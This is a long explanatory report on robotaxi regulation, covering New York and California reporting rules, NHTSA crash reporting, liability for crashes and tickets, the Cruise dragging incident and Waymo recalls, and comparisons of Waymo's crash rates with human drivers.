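The company must also notify the department of any crash within four hours, even if it only damaged property. The city first proposed a two-hour limit, then doubled it after public comments. The NYC DOT application form goes further than the rule, because the company also agrees to notify the police and to report any significant traffic disruption. That would probably include a test car blocking Broadway for half an hour without a crash.

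### What the public has seen

Waymo's reports to the city should include every takeover, but the department's web page on the program gives only the permit's dates, fleet size and area.

A records request is the obvious way to get the reports, but it can be slow. The department took more than six months to answer Parmar's 2024 request for permit applications, and Waymo's test lasted about seven months.

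The reply might also omit some information, because companies can ask the department to withhold trade secrets and anything whose release would substantially harm their competitive position. They must mark each passage they want withheld as confidential and give specific reasons, and the department decides whether to agree.

Reporters have learned more from license plates. Streetsblog's *Tuesday's Headlines* (2026) looked up the plates of eight Waymo cars, using some numbers provided by the city, and found 38 speed camera tickets between early April and mid-July. The cars also had four bus lane tickets and one for running a red light. All the tickets came after the testing permits expired, so people were driving the cars. Waymo said its partners had hired the drivers, and it promised a review.

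The tickets can't support Streetsblog's conclusion that the cars are safe until humans take over. Cameras don't record a failure to yield or a late stop, and the people may have driven more miles than the software did, and on different roads. The tickets could still matter if Waymo applies again, because applicants must disclose recent speeding by their safety drivers, though it is unclear whether someone who drives a Waymo by hand to collect data counts as a safety driver.

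### Federal crash reports

NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety agency, has required crash reports since June 2021 under a "standing general order". It sent the first version to 108 companies and gave them 24 hours to report the worst crashes, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021).

The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and gives companies more time to report crashes. A crash counts if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it, even if a person took over at the last second.

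| Result of the crash | Automated driving system (Levels 3–5) | Supervised system (Level 2) |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to the hospital, an airbag going off, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist hit | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle towed away | Report within five days | No report |
| Damage over $1,000 | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
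| Less damage, but the company's car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Other minor damage | No report | No report |

If one of Eastline's cars clips a parked van on 3 May 2027 and does $400 of damage, Eastline must notify the city within four hours and NHTSA by 15 June. If the van had instead backed into Eastline's stopped car, Eastline would still have to notify the city, but not NHTSA. If a Tesla Cybercab running as a Level 2 car clipped the van in Manhattan, Tesla would not have to report it to either agency.

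The order applies only to companies that NHTSA has named, so a new company may not have to report anything until the agency adds it. Named companies that fail to report risk fines of up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

Peter Simshauser, NHTSA's chief counsel, said the 2025 changes would let developers "spend less time on unnecessary process" (FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025)). Consumer Reports objected in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) that the new version drops some reports and does little about crashes that companies fail to report. Underreporting mostly affects supervised cars, because their makers may not know about a crash until the owner contacts them, whereas a robotaxi company usually has detailed data almost at once.

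NHTSA publishes the reports as spreadsheets. It removes the day of the crash and part of the vehicle's identification number, and companies can claim confidentiality for three items:

- the version of the driving system
- whether the car was within its operating conditions
- the written account of what happened.

Withholding the third matters most to outside readers, because the remaining fields rarely explain why a crash happened. NHTSA withholds the material until its chief counsel rules on the confidentiality claim. It does not accept claims for anything else on the form, reasoning that police reports and crash databases already make such information public.

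NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that companies don't have to report their mileage or fleet size, so readers can't calculate a crash rate from the published files. Reports to the agency since 2021 include 1,352 crashes in California and 237 in Texas, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee. Robotaxis have driven far more in California, so the higher count there doesn't mean they are more dangerous.

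The order runs until April 2028. In 2025 the agency planned to propose a permanent rule, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*. NHTSA's later request to keep collecting reports for three more years, *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, still relies on the order.

### What California changed

From 2014, California required companies to report each year how often their test cars "disengaged", meaning that the system shut off or a safety driver took over. The California DMV published the figures with a warning that they were not designed for comparing companies. The requirement never covered commercial service, so the reports left out the largest fleet's ordinary taxi trips.

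The April 2026 rules replaced these counts. Companies must now report their miles and each time a safety driver takes over because a malfunction keeps the system from driving reliably. For each driverless car that has to be retrieved from a traffic lane, they must report how long it was stopped, whether it was in the way of an emergency vehicle, and whether other cars from the same fleet got stuck at the same time.

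Companies must also report hard braking by their test cars, defined as slowing by at least 3 meters per second (about 7 mph) at a rate of roughly half the acceleration of gravity or more. The committee's paper cites a study in which 58% of the crashes that self-driving companies reported to the state from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions, and a car that brakes hard for no good reason is more likely to be hit from behind. The requirement covers only roads with speed limits of 35 mph or higher. New York couldn't copy it unchanged, because the usual limit there is 25 mph.

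Companies with any type of permit must now file crash reports with the state in the federal format, and they must keep filing even if the federal government stops requiring the reports.

The California DMV dropped disengagement counts because they mixed failures with routine and precautionary takeovers and so "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The industry had made the same argument. But the change could leave some dangerous errors unreported. If the software starts to turn into a cyclist's path without detecting a problem and the safety driver stops it, a company might decide it has nothing to report because nothing has obviously malfunctioned. New York requires companies to report every takeover, which is the better choice for a small test that officials can examine case by case.

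The CPUC separately collects reports on passenger service, including rides and the miles driven with and without passengers. Its data on long stops also covers cars that eventually moved on their own, as most did in the San Francisco power cut.

### Why takeovers per mile mislead

Suppose Eastline and a rival, Northgate, run identical software that makes a mistake needing a takeover once every 1,000 miles on quiet streets and once every 100 miles on crowded streets. Each company tests for 10,000 miles.

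Eastline's safety drivers take over only when necessary, while Northgate tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy, which adds two precautionary takeovers for every necessary one.

| | Eastline | Northgate |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet miles | 9,000 | 2,000 |
| Crowded miles | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| Necessary takeovers | 9 + 10 = 19 | 2 + 80 = 82 |
| Precautionary takeovers | 0 | 164 |
| Total | 19 | 246 |
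| Miles per takeover | 526 | 41 |

Eastline looks 13 times better, although the software is the same. Differences in routes account for a factor of about 4.3, and differences in takeover policy account for a factor of 3.

A company that knows officials will judge it by the number of times its safety drivers take over can lower that number by avoiding Midtown, or by telling drivers to wait a little longer before they step in, which is dangerous. The count is more useful for tracking one company over time, on the same streets and with the same instructions to drivers. It would be more useful still if the company sorted takeovers by type of street and shared its simulations of them.

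### Trade secrets, privacy and public access

Companies argue that detailed reports would show rivals where their software performs poorly. In 2022 Waymo sued the California DMV to stop it from releasing parts of a permit application, including how the company handles emergencies, and a judge granted an injunction. Companies also say that raw numbers mislead the public, and the example of Eastline and Northgate suggests this can happen.

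Sam Schwartz, the former New York traffic commissioner, told THE CITY that "all of the AV companies have been opaque with their data", according to West Side Spirit. He wants independent studies before driverless cars arrive. In an April commentary in Streetsblog (2026), two transportation experts said any new permit should require independent disclosure, with public figures on cars, miles, incidents and time spent parked or moving. They noted that all 10 people who wrote Waymo's main safety study work for Waymo.

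Waymo replies that it already publishes more than the law requires. Its safety website lists 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, and Waymo (2025) describes files that match its crashes to federal report numbers, so anyone can look up the public version of each report. The mileage is useful because the federal data lacks it, but it comes only from Waymo, which could stop publishing it. The total also counts only miles with no driver, so it excludes the New York tests.

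NHTSA's approach is a fair compromise. It is hard to call a crash or a blocked lane on a public street a trade secret when any bystander could have filmed it. How the software made its decision is easier to defend as a secret, and officials can study that in private. California lets outside experts review safety cases under confidentiality agreements. If raw numbers mislead, that is a reason to publish the routes and takeover policies too.

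Passenger privacy is a stronger objection, but it barely applies to New York's tests because Waymo carried no passengers there, though it would apply to a taxi pilot. In 2014 the city released records of taxi trips with the cab numbers disguised, and a software developer recovered the numbers within hours. The TLC now publishes pickups and drop-offs by zone instead of exact location. A 10-car pilot might need further protection, since a single 3 a.m. trip from a quiet zone could identify the rider. Publishing monthly totals would mostly prevent this.

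### What a city would need to judge a pilot

A city could judge a small pilot with six measures, most of which some government already collects.

| Measure | Existing source | What the city would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Miles with the system on, by type of street and hour | New York's rule covers miles, places and hours | A breakdown by type of street |
| All crashes and injuries | New York's four-hour notice, then the federal reports | Matching definitions for human drivers' crashes |
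| Takeovers and their likely outcome | New York's rule covers takeovers | A simulation of what the car would have done |
| Minutes spent blocking a lane | California's reports to the DMV and CPUC | Short stops as well as long ones |
| Traffic violations | New York's rule | Separate counts for the software and the safety driver |
| Requests for remote help, and waiting times | None of the rules in New York or California | The data itself, once cars run without a driver |

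Matching definitions are hard to get. Schwartz's team blamed problems in its July report on discrepancies between city agencies' crash data and definitions, according to Gothamist's *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers*.

All of this also relies on companies reporting honestly, which California accused Cruise of failing to do after its 2023 crash. The city could check some of the companies' data against police reports, camera tickets and 311 complaints.

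NYC DOT could get much of the missing detail without a new rule, because it already sets the format of the reports. It could also publish monthly totals and agree with each company, before the first drive, on which items will stay confidential.

Philadelphia has less leverage because Pennsylvania's transportation department controls Waymo's rollout there. When the City Council held a hearing on the tests, Waymo sent only written testimony, PhillyVoice reported. New York City can require companies to provide data as a condition of its permit, as long as the state lets the city keep its permit requirement.

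## Who answers for a crash or a traffic violation?

When a self-driving car hits someone, the police decide whether to write a ticket, an insurer or jury decides who pays the injured person, a prosecutor decides whether to file criminal charges, and a regulator decides whether the company keeps its permit. Their decisions can differ widely. After a Cruise robotaxi dragged a woman along a San Francisco street in 2023, the company lost its permits and paid criminal and civil penalties, but the police had no way to ticket a driverless car.

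### Tickets

Until July 2026, California's law on moving violations applied only to human drivers, so an officer who saw a driverless car break a rule had nobody to cite. Officers could still write parking tickets. According to AutoSpies, an officer in San Bruno watched a Waymo car make an illegal U-turn in September 2025 and could not issue a ticket.

Since 1 July 2026, California officers have been able to send the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". Under the procedure in the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), the officer can tell the manufacturer's remote staff that a notice is coming, then leave it in the car with the registration and insurance papers. The manufacturer must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer marks the driving as dangerous. The Washington Times (2026)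 reported that the DMV investigates and can restrict, suspend or revoke the permit of a manufacturer that fails to fix the problem.

The notice works more like points on a license than like a fine. That is probably sensible, because a fine of a few hundred dollars would matter little to a company with thousands of cars, while a company with a pattern of notices could lose its permit. The weakness is that the company itself delivers the notice to its regulator, the DMV. It can also lose its permit for failing to do so, but only if the DMV finds out.

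Texas traffic law treats the owner of the driving system as its operator, so officials can fine a company directly. Austin's school district recorded Waymo cars illegally passing its stopped buses 19 times and issued many $300 tickets. Tickets for all 19 would have cost Waymo only $5,700.

In New York, an officer can ticket the safety driver of a test car. When a camera records speeding or a red-light violation, the state already charges the car's owner, whoever was driving. Waymo's manually driven cars got 38 speed camera tickets in 2026, which came to $1,900 at $50 each. Bill A11500 would also make the owner of a driverless car liable for violations that an officer sees. During a permitted test, even a $50 ticket could give the city DOT grounds to suspend the permit.

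### One injury with a safety driver

Suppose one of Eastline's test cars turns off Broadway at 72nd Street and hits a nurse who is crossing with the walk signal. She breaks her ankle and misses four months of work.

New York's no-fault insurance pays first. The insurer of the car that hit her covers her medical bills and part of her lost pay, up to $50,000 in all, whoever caused the crash. It pays at most $2,000 a month for lost pay, so she would receive $8,000 for the four months. In exchange, she can sue for pain and suffering only if she has a "serious injury", which the law defines with a list that includes fractures.

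The nurse's simplest claim is negligence, meaning that someone failed to take reasonable care. The safety driver had a duty to watch the crosswalk and brake. Eastline is liable for what its employees do at work, and New York also makes a car's owner liable for the negligence of anyone who drives it with permission. The nurse therefore has to prove only that the safety driver looked away or braked too late, and the cabin camera footage may show whether that happened.

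The claim is harder if the software swerved toward her too late for an attentive person to stop it. She would then have to show that Eastline tested the car carelessly, or bring a product liability claim, which holds a manufacturer responsible for a defective product.

### The same injury without one

If nobody was in the car, the no-fault payment stays the same because it depends on the car's insurance, not on the driver. The lawsuit changes because New York's owner-liability law covers the negligence of a person who uses or operates the car, and nobody was driving. A court might treat Eastline as the operator and ask whether the car drove as a careful person would. New York's courts have not settled that question, since driverless taxis are illegal in the state.

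If the court refused, the nurse would have to prove that Eastline was careless in its engineering or operations, or that the product was defective. To prove a design defect, New York plaintiffs usually have to show that a safer design was feasible. That takes expert witnesses and access to the software's records, which could cost more than a court would award for a broken ankle.

She would have some advantages. The car's cameras and sensors would have recorded the crash from several angles, and a company that builds, owns and runs its cars can't easily blame somebody else. Most such cases would probably settle. A product claim might also help people with less serious injuries. The serious-injury requirement applies to negligence in the use or operation of a vehicle, so a claimant could argue that it doesn't cover defective software. Eastline would reply that the injury came from driving,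 like any other crash injury.

Bill A11500 counts the automated system as the driver only for traffic law and doesn't mention compensation, so it leaves open who pays after a crash. Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen have proposed holding the "computer driver" to the same duty of care as a human driver and making the manufacturer responsible when it falls short.

### What the 2026 budget changed

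The budget that New York passed in May 2026 made it harder to win damages after any car crash. Under the text from the New York State Senate, an injury no longer qualifies as serious just because it keeps someone from nearly all their usual activities for at least 90 of the first 180 days. If the nurse had torn a muscle instead of breaking a bone, her four months at home would have met that test under the old law. She would now have to prove a significant or permanent limitation.

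The budget also bars people from recovering anything if they were more at fault than those they are suing. Suppose the nurse had crossed against the signal and her losses were $200,000. If a jury put 40% of the blame on her, she would receive $120,000 under the old law or the new one. At 60%, she would have received $80,000 before and would receive nothing now.

A robotaxi's sensors log where a pedestrian was looking, how fast she was walking and what color the signal was, and the company has that evidence from the start. An injured pedestrian needs the same recording because so much depends on whether her share of the fault is 49% or 51%. A state that allowed driverless taxis could require companies to hand over the recording promptly.

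A third change caps pain-and-suffering damages at $100,000 for certain claimants who are partly at fault, such as uninsured drivers and those convicted of driving while impaired. The cap does not affect pedestrians. All three changes apply to lawsuits that began after the act took effect.

### The city's protection

The nurse might also sue the city, perhaps because a missing sign contributed to the crash or because the city DOT approved tests at a crowded corner. The indemnity clause in the NYC DOT rule would then make Eastline pay the city's costs, but it gives the nurse no new rights.

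Under the clause, the company can pay only as much as its insurance and assets cover. The clause also binds only permit holders, so it would not cover a crash involving one of Tesla's Cybercabs.

### Criminal charges

The safety driver could face a criminal charge as well as a lawsuit. In New York City, a driver who injures a pedestrian by carelessly failing to yield in a crosswalk commits a misdemeanor punishable by up to 30 days in jail. If no one is in the car, it is not obvious who could be charged under that law.

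A prosecutor could charge the company, but New York generally requires proof that the company's board or a senior manager authorized the crime or recklessly tolerated it. Ignoring repeated reports of cars failing to yield might meet that standard, but a software error that nobody knew about probably would not.

An Arizona prosecutor decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable for the Tempe crash. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in that position a "moral crumple zone" because the human absorbs the blame for a failure of the whole system. The term only partly fits the Tempe operator, because she had been watching television.

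### Cruise

Cruise faced criminal charges over what it told the government about a crash. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing at Fifth and Market Streets against the signal, throwing her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The driver fled. The robotaxi braked hard but ran over her and then stopped.

The car then moved again. Its software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and its rule in that situation was to pull out of traffic and stop safely. The car dragged the woman, who was pinned underneath, for about 20 feet at up to about 7 miles per hour, injuring her further. Cruise later settled with her, reportedly for between $8 million and $12 million.

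Cruise's staff met city, state and federal officials the next day. By then more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, according to an investigation by a law firm that Cruise hired. The staff planned to play the video without explaining it, but connection problems interrupted it in some meetings, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise's first written crash report to NHTSA left it out too. The company also gave reporters an account that ended before the car moved again.

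The California DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise disputed this and said it had shown the DMV the full video. Two days after the suspension, Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide. In November it recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned.

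| Agency | Penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 | Withholding information about the crash |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million | Incomplete crash reports |
| US Department of Justice | $500,000 criminal fine | A false report meant to influence a federal investigation |

The law firm blamed poor leadership and bad judgment and did not find that employees had set out to deceive regulators. But in November 2024, Cruise admitted to the Justice Department that it had filed a false report, in an agreement that let it avoid trial if it met certain conditions.

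All three fines were for what Cruise reported, not for how the car drove. They totaled about $2.1 million, far less than the settlement with the woman. The suspension hurt Cruise much more, because the company lost its main market and the confidence of its owner, General Motors. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business after spending more than $10 billion on it.

A company that had told regulators everything on the first day would still have needed to fix its software, but it might have kept its permits. The threat of suspension therefore gives companies a strong reason to be honest, if officials have a decent chance of finding out what they leave out. In this case, the DMV learned of the omission only because another agency had seen more of the video.

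### Federal investigations of Waymo

NHTSA can investigate a company's cars and order a recall if it finds a safety defect, though most companies file recalls before being ordered to. A robotaxi recall is usually a software update, and the cars stay in service. The table lists Waymo's recalls from May 2025 to November 2026.

| Filed | Fault | Cars | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Hitting gates, chains and similar barriers | 1,212 | NHTSA closed its investigation in July 2025 |
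| December 2025 | Passing stopped school buses | 3,067 | NHTSA began reviewing the fix in November 2026 |
| May 2026 | Slowing but not stopping for flooded lanes on faster roads | 3,791 | Tighter weather limits while Waymo developed a fix |
| June 2026 | Driving into freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Waymo cars entered another one in November |
| November 2026 | Driving in closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Waymo was still developing a fix |
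| November 2026 | Moving off despite police hand signals | 4,488 | Waymo had already updated the software |

NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front of it and past its extended stop arm while children were getting off.

Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA. It had designed its cars not to hold up buses. After a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior, some stopped correctly for a school bus but then drove off because the software treated them as being in its way. Waymo identified the problem in October and updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. It counted 12 citations and no collisions.

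On 24 November, NHTSA asked Waymo whether it would stop running during school-bus hours, as Austin's schools had requested (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo declined in December, saying its software fixes were enough (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

NHTSA now doubts that they were. On 6 November 2026 it opened a review of 2,895 cars because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had improved the cars' behavior and had received no citations since March. Outsiders can't tell whether the rate fell because the total number of incidents is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The review could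 lead to another recall.

At least one of the later incidents had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes a Waymo car that stopped for a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026 and sent remote staff a query about whether the bus's signals were active. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past. Five cars with human drivers also passed the stopped bus, but that doesn't excuse the answer. The agent's location also weakens the case for blaming overseas staff for this kind of mistake.

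A software recall aimed at one fault would not have prevented this incident. The NTSB is still investigating it and can recommend changes, but it can't fine the company or order a recall.

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026) into whether the car had been cautious enough for a school street at drop-off time. The investigation appears to be unresolved.

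The freeway recalls also raise doubt about whether fixes work. In June Waymo attributed the problem partly to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, and partly to a failure to recognize construction zones. Five months later its cars entered another construction zone near Burlingame, and Waymo filed the two latest recalls eight days after California's freeway ban. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the total as 4,488 cars. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871, but that was the June figure and was probably reused.

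The state acted sooner because it controls permission to drive, while a federal recall mainly requires a company to fix a defect. Cities and states therefore can't rely on NHTSA alone, even though its engineers know more about the cars.

### Britain's answer

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the authorized company is responsible for how a self-driving car drives. Someone in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for speeding or dangerous driving while the system is in control, but must still insure the car, make sure children wear seat belts and take over when the car signals that they need to. Passengers in a robotaxi have no driving duties.

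If the car runs a red light, officials can fine the company, order it to fix the fault or suspend the car's authorization. A company that hides or falsifies safety information commits a crime, and the managers responsible can be guilty too, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured. This offense closely matches what Cruise did in San Francisco, so a company that did the same in Britain would face charges once these rules are in force.

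Compensation falls under an older law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. When an insured car officially listed as self-driving causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must pay the injured person and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The nurse would not need to prove that the software was defective or that anybody was careless. If she was partly to blame, she would receive less, but the law has no cutoff at 50% fault.

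She would still have to show that the car at least partly caused the accident, and the act doesn't define what it means for software to cause one. If a child runs out from behind a parked SUV, as in Santa Monica, the insurer could argue that the child caused the crash and that no driver could have stopped. A British court would probably still have to compare the car with a careful human driver.

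## Are driverless taxis safer than human drivers, and would that hold in New York?

On ordinary city streets, Waymo's driverless cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, and an independent study supports the company's own figures. They would probably also be safer than New York's taxi and app drivers, but the evidence for this is weaker because it compares different cities. The other robotaxi companies publish too little data for outsiders to judge their safety.

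### Waymo's own comparison

Waymo's staff wrote the main peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). It compares crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with police records of human drivers' crashes, sorting the crashes into 11 types.

Waymo has since applied the same method to 271.3 million miles, through June 2026. About 92 million of those miles were in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. The company reports 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about 183 instead of 1,024. It reports 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, or three instead of 58.

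Chance matters more when the counts are small. With 183 crashes, the true reduction is probably between 79% and 85%, but with three crashes it could be anywhere from 85% to 99%. The table shows similar 95% ranges for the main types of injury crash, calculated from Waymo's counts and treating the human figure as exact.

| Injury crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
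|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |
| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 90–100% |
| Sideswipes and other side contact | 68 | 12 | 82% | 69–91% |
| With cyclists | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| With motorcyclists | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

Rear-end crashes show the smallest percentage reduction and make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. A car that never tailgates can still be hit from behind by another driver.

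Waymo makes two adjustments that raise the human crash rate it compares its cars with. It gives more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most, because dense areas have more crashes. It also assumes that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes to the police, a national estimate that may not fit every city. Without the second adjustment, Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would fall to about 74%.

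The comparison leaves out freeways because Waymo has driven too little on them. The results therefore don't apply to New York's FDR Drive, or to the kind of road where its cars kept entering construction zones in 2026.

### Checks from insurers

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that car insurers fund, paid for its own study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The study used the crash reports that companies filed with federal regulators from July 2021 to December 2024.

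Those reports are hard to compare with police records because companies at the time had to report almost any contact, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read each account and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors and the company's fame. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 of 736 crashes. Of these, 64 involved a driverless Waymo, over about 50 million miles of driverless travel.

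That gave Waymo 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas, or 68% fewer (95% range 60–75%). Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes (68–89%), and its cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often.

Waymo had three crashes with cyclists, while human drivers would have had about 2.5 over the same distance. Three crashes are too few to show whether Waymo is better or worse than human drivers. Waymo's later figures are more useful because they cover five times as many miles, with nine injury crashes against 65 expected.

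The two studies also differ on San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes and the IIHS figures imply about 76% fewer. Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, and IIHS uses 1.27. IIHS averaged over a wide area that includes Oakland and did not correct for unreported crashes, while Waymo weighted its rate toward the dense streets its cars use. Waymo's approach matches those streets better but depends more on modeling.

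Both studies rely on mileage that Waymo reports voluntarily. Overstated mileage could explain the whole IIHS result only if Waymo had reported about three times its true miles, which is hard to believe.

The size of the advantage depends on the type of crash. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) quoted Waymo's claim that its cars are "more than 10 times safer than the average human driver". By Waymo's figures, human drivers have about 19 times as many crashes with serious injuries as its cars, but between five and six times as many crashes with any injury. By the IIHS figures, they have about three times as many crashes serious enough to report to the police.

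Part of the difference in injuries comes from empty cars, which have nobody inside to hurt. Nobody was aboard 31 of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS count. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimated that empty cars account for about 42% of the gap in how often a crash injures someone. Among reasonably severe crashes, 28% of those involving driverless cars caused an injury, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. The figure was 44% when the driverless car had passengers.

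Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with an airbag deployment are also down 82%. This shows that empty cars can't explain most of the reduction. An empty car also can't injure the person who would otherwise have been driving it.

Insurance claims provide another check, because people who want compensation have a reason to come forward. A study of 25.3 million driverless miles by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on insuring driverless cars. Compared with people driving 2018 to 2021 models, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer safety equipment explains little of the difference. These are third-party claims, which depend partly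 on who was at fault, so they largely leave out crashes in which someone else hit the robotaxi.

These methods all miss dangerous driving that does not cause a collision, such as passing a stopped school bus. They also combine results from many versions of the software, so a good average does not guarantee that the next version will be as safe.

### The Hunter College report

In July 2026, Sam Schwartz's research program at Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans compared Waymo with the drivers it would replace in New York. According to Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion*, Waymo had 67% fewer injury crashes per mile than the city's taxis and app-hailed cars, but its rate of crashes causing death or serious injury was one and a half times theirs. Open Plans also reported that the city's taxi and app drivers were 14 times safer than the average New York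 driver.

The claim about serious crashes was based on three Waymo crashes over 220 million miles and 16 crashes by the city's for-hire vehicles over 1.75 billion miles, according to City Journal, a conservative magazine that criticized the report. That is 0.014 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 0.009 for the for-hire fleet. The report gave 95% ranges of 0.003–0.040 and 0.005–0.015, which overlap too much to show which was safer. One of the three Waymo crashes was a pile-up that began when a human driver going 98 mph hit a line of cars at a red light (Miller, 2026, *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*).

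The larger error was using different definitions of serious injury. For all vehicles in the city, the researchers used police records and a broad definition that includes fractures and concussions. For taxis and app cars, they used TLC figures, which include only "critical" injuries that threaten life or are likely to cause long-term impairment. A broken leg would therefore count in the citywide figures but usually not in those for taxis and app cars.

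City Journal showed the problem by comparing all serious crashes with fatal ones. Citywide, 3,188 crashes caused a death or serious injury, and 252 of those were fatal, a ratio of about 13 to one. For the for-hire fleet, the count was 16, of which 15 were fatal. It isn't plausible that almost every serious taxi crash kills someone, so the fleet's count probably leaves out many nonfatal crashes. At the citywide ratio, the fleet would have had about 190 serious crashes, or 0.11 per million miles, roughly eight times Waymo's rate.

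The researchers retracted the safety analysis after Waymo pointed out flaws. In their revised version, Waymo had 62% fewer injury crashes and 87% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than the city's for-hire vehicles, Nessen reported. City Journal's rough correction also came to 87%.

The claim that professional drivers are 14 times safer probably came from the same mismatch. After correction, their rate would be 0.11, close to the rate of about 0.13 that the claim implies for all New York drivers. In the report's data on all injury crashes, Uber and Lyft drivers did slightly worse than other drivers, and yellow cab drivers did worse still.

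The current web page for Open Plans' report, *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*, keeps some of the original criticism. It calls Waymo's record "encouraging" but says its cars need to drive more miles in more conditions. It still says that for-hire drivers are safer than everyday drivers, which the figures above don't support well. It also recommends that New York license a robotaxi company only after the company has compared its safety record with that of professional drivers. That is a sensible request, even though the first attempt at the comparison went wrong.

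Schwartz told Nessen that "there's still problems", but said that about a dozen Waymo rides in San Francisco had felt completely safe. He expects robotaxis to eventually be clearly safer than professional drivers. He still worries that 10 companies might enter the market and that not all would keep to the speed limit as Waymo does.

The revised comparison also has limits. It compares Waymo's driving in other cities with human driving in New York, and the difference in streets could favor either side. Waymo must report any alleged injury, while New York's police records miss some injuries, which probably makes Waymo look a little worse than it is.

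### How many miles it takes

Deaths are the hardest outcome to measure because they are so rare. If a fleet's true death rate were *r* per mile, its chance of driving *n* miles without a death would be e^(−*rn*). Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below *r* takes about 3 ÷ *r* miles without a death, the distance at which that chance falls to 5%.

In 2016, RAND researchers calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show a lower death rate than the American rate in 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. They would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death (3 ÷ 0.0000000109). Eight cars driving 100 miles a day each would cover 292,000 miles a year, so they would need about 940 years. That estimate is optimistic, because driving 100 miles at Manhattan's average of 8 mph takes more than 12 hours.

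New York's professional drivers are a harder standard to beat. They had 15 fatal crashes over 1.75 billion miles, or about 0.86 per 100 million miles. To show a lower rate, driverless taxis would have to travel 350 million miles without a fatal crash, which would take eight cars about 1,200 years.

Waymo's whole fleet has driven almost 275 million miles and, by City Journal's count, has been in two fatal crashes. In both, the person who died was outside the Waymo. In the four urban areas covered by the IIHS data, human drivers were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles off the freeways. As a rough comparison, Waymo would have been in about six fatal crashes at that rate. The human rate is higher than the national death rate partly because it counts every vehicle in a crash.

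Two is fewer than six, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time by chance. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles to draw a statistical conclusion about deaths.

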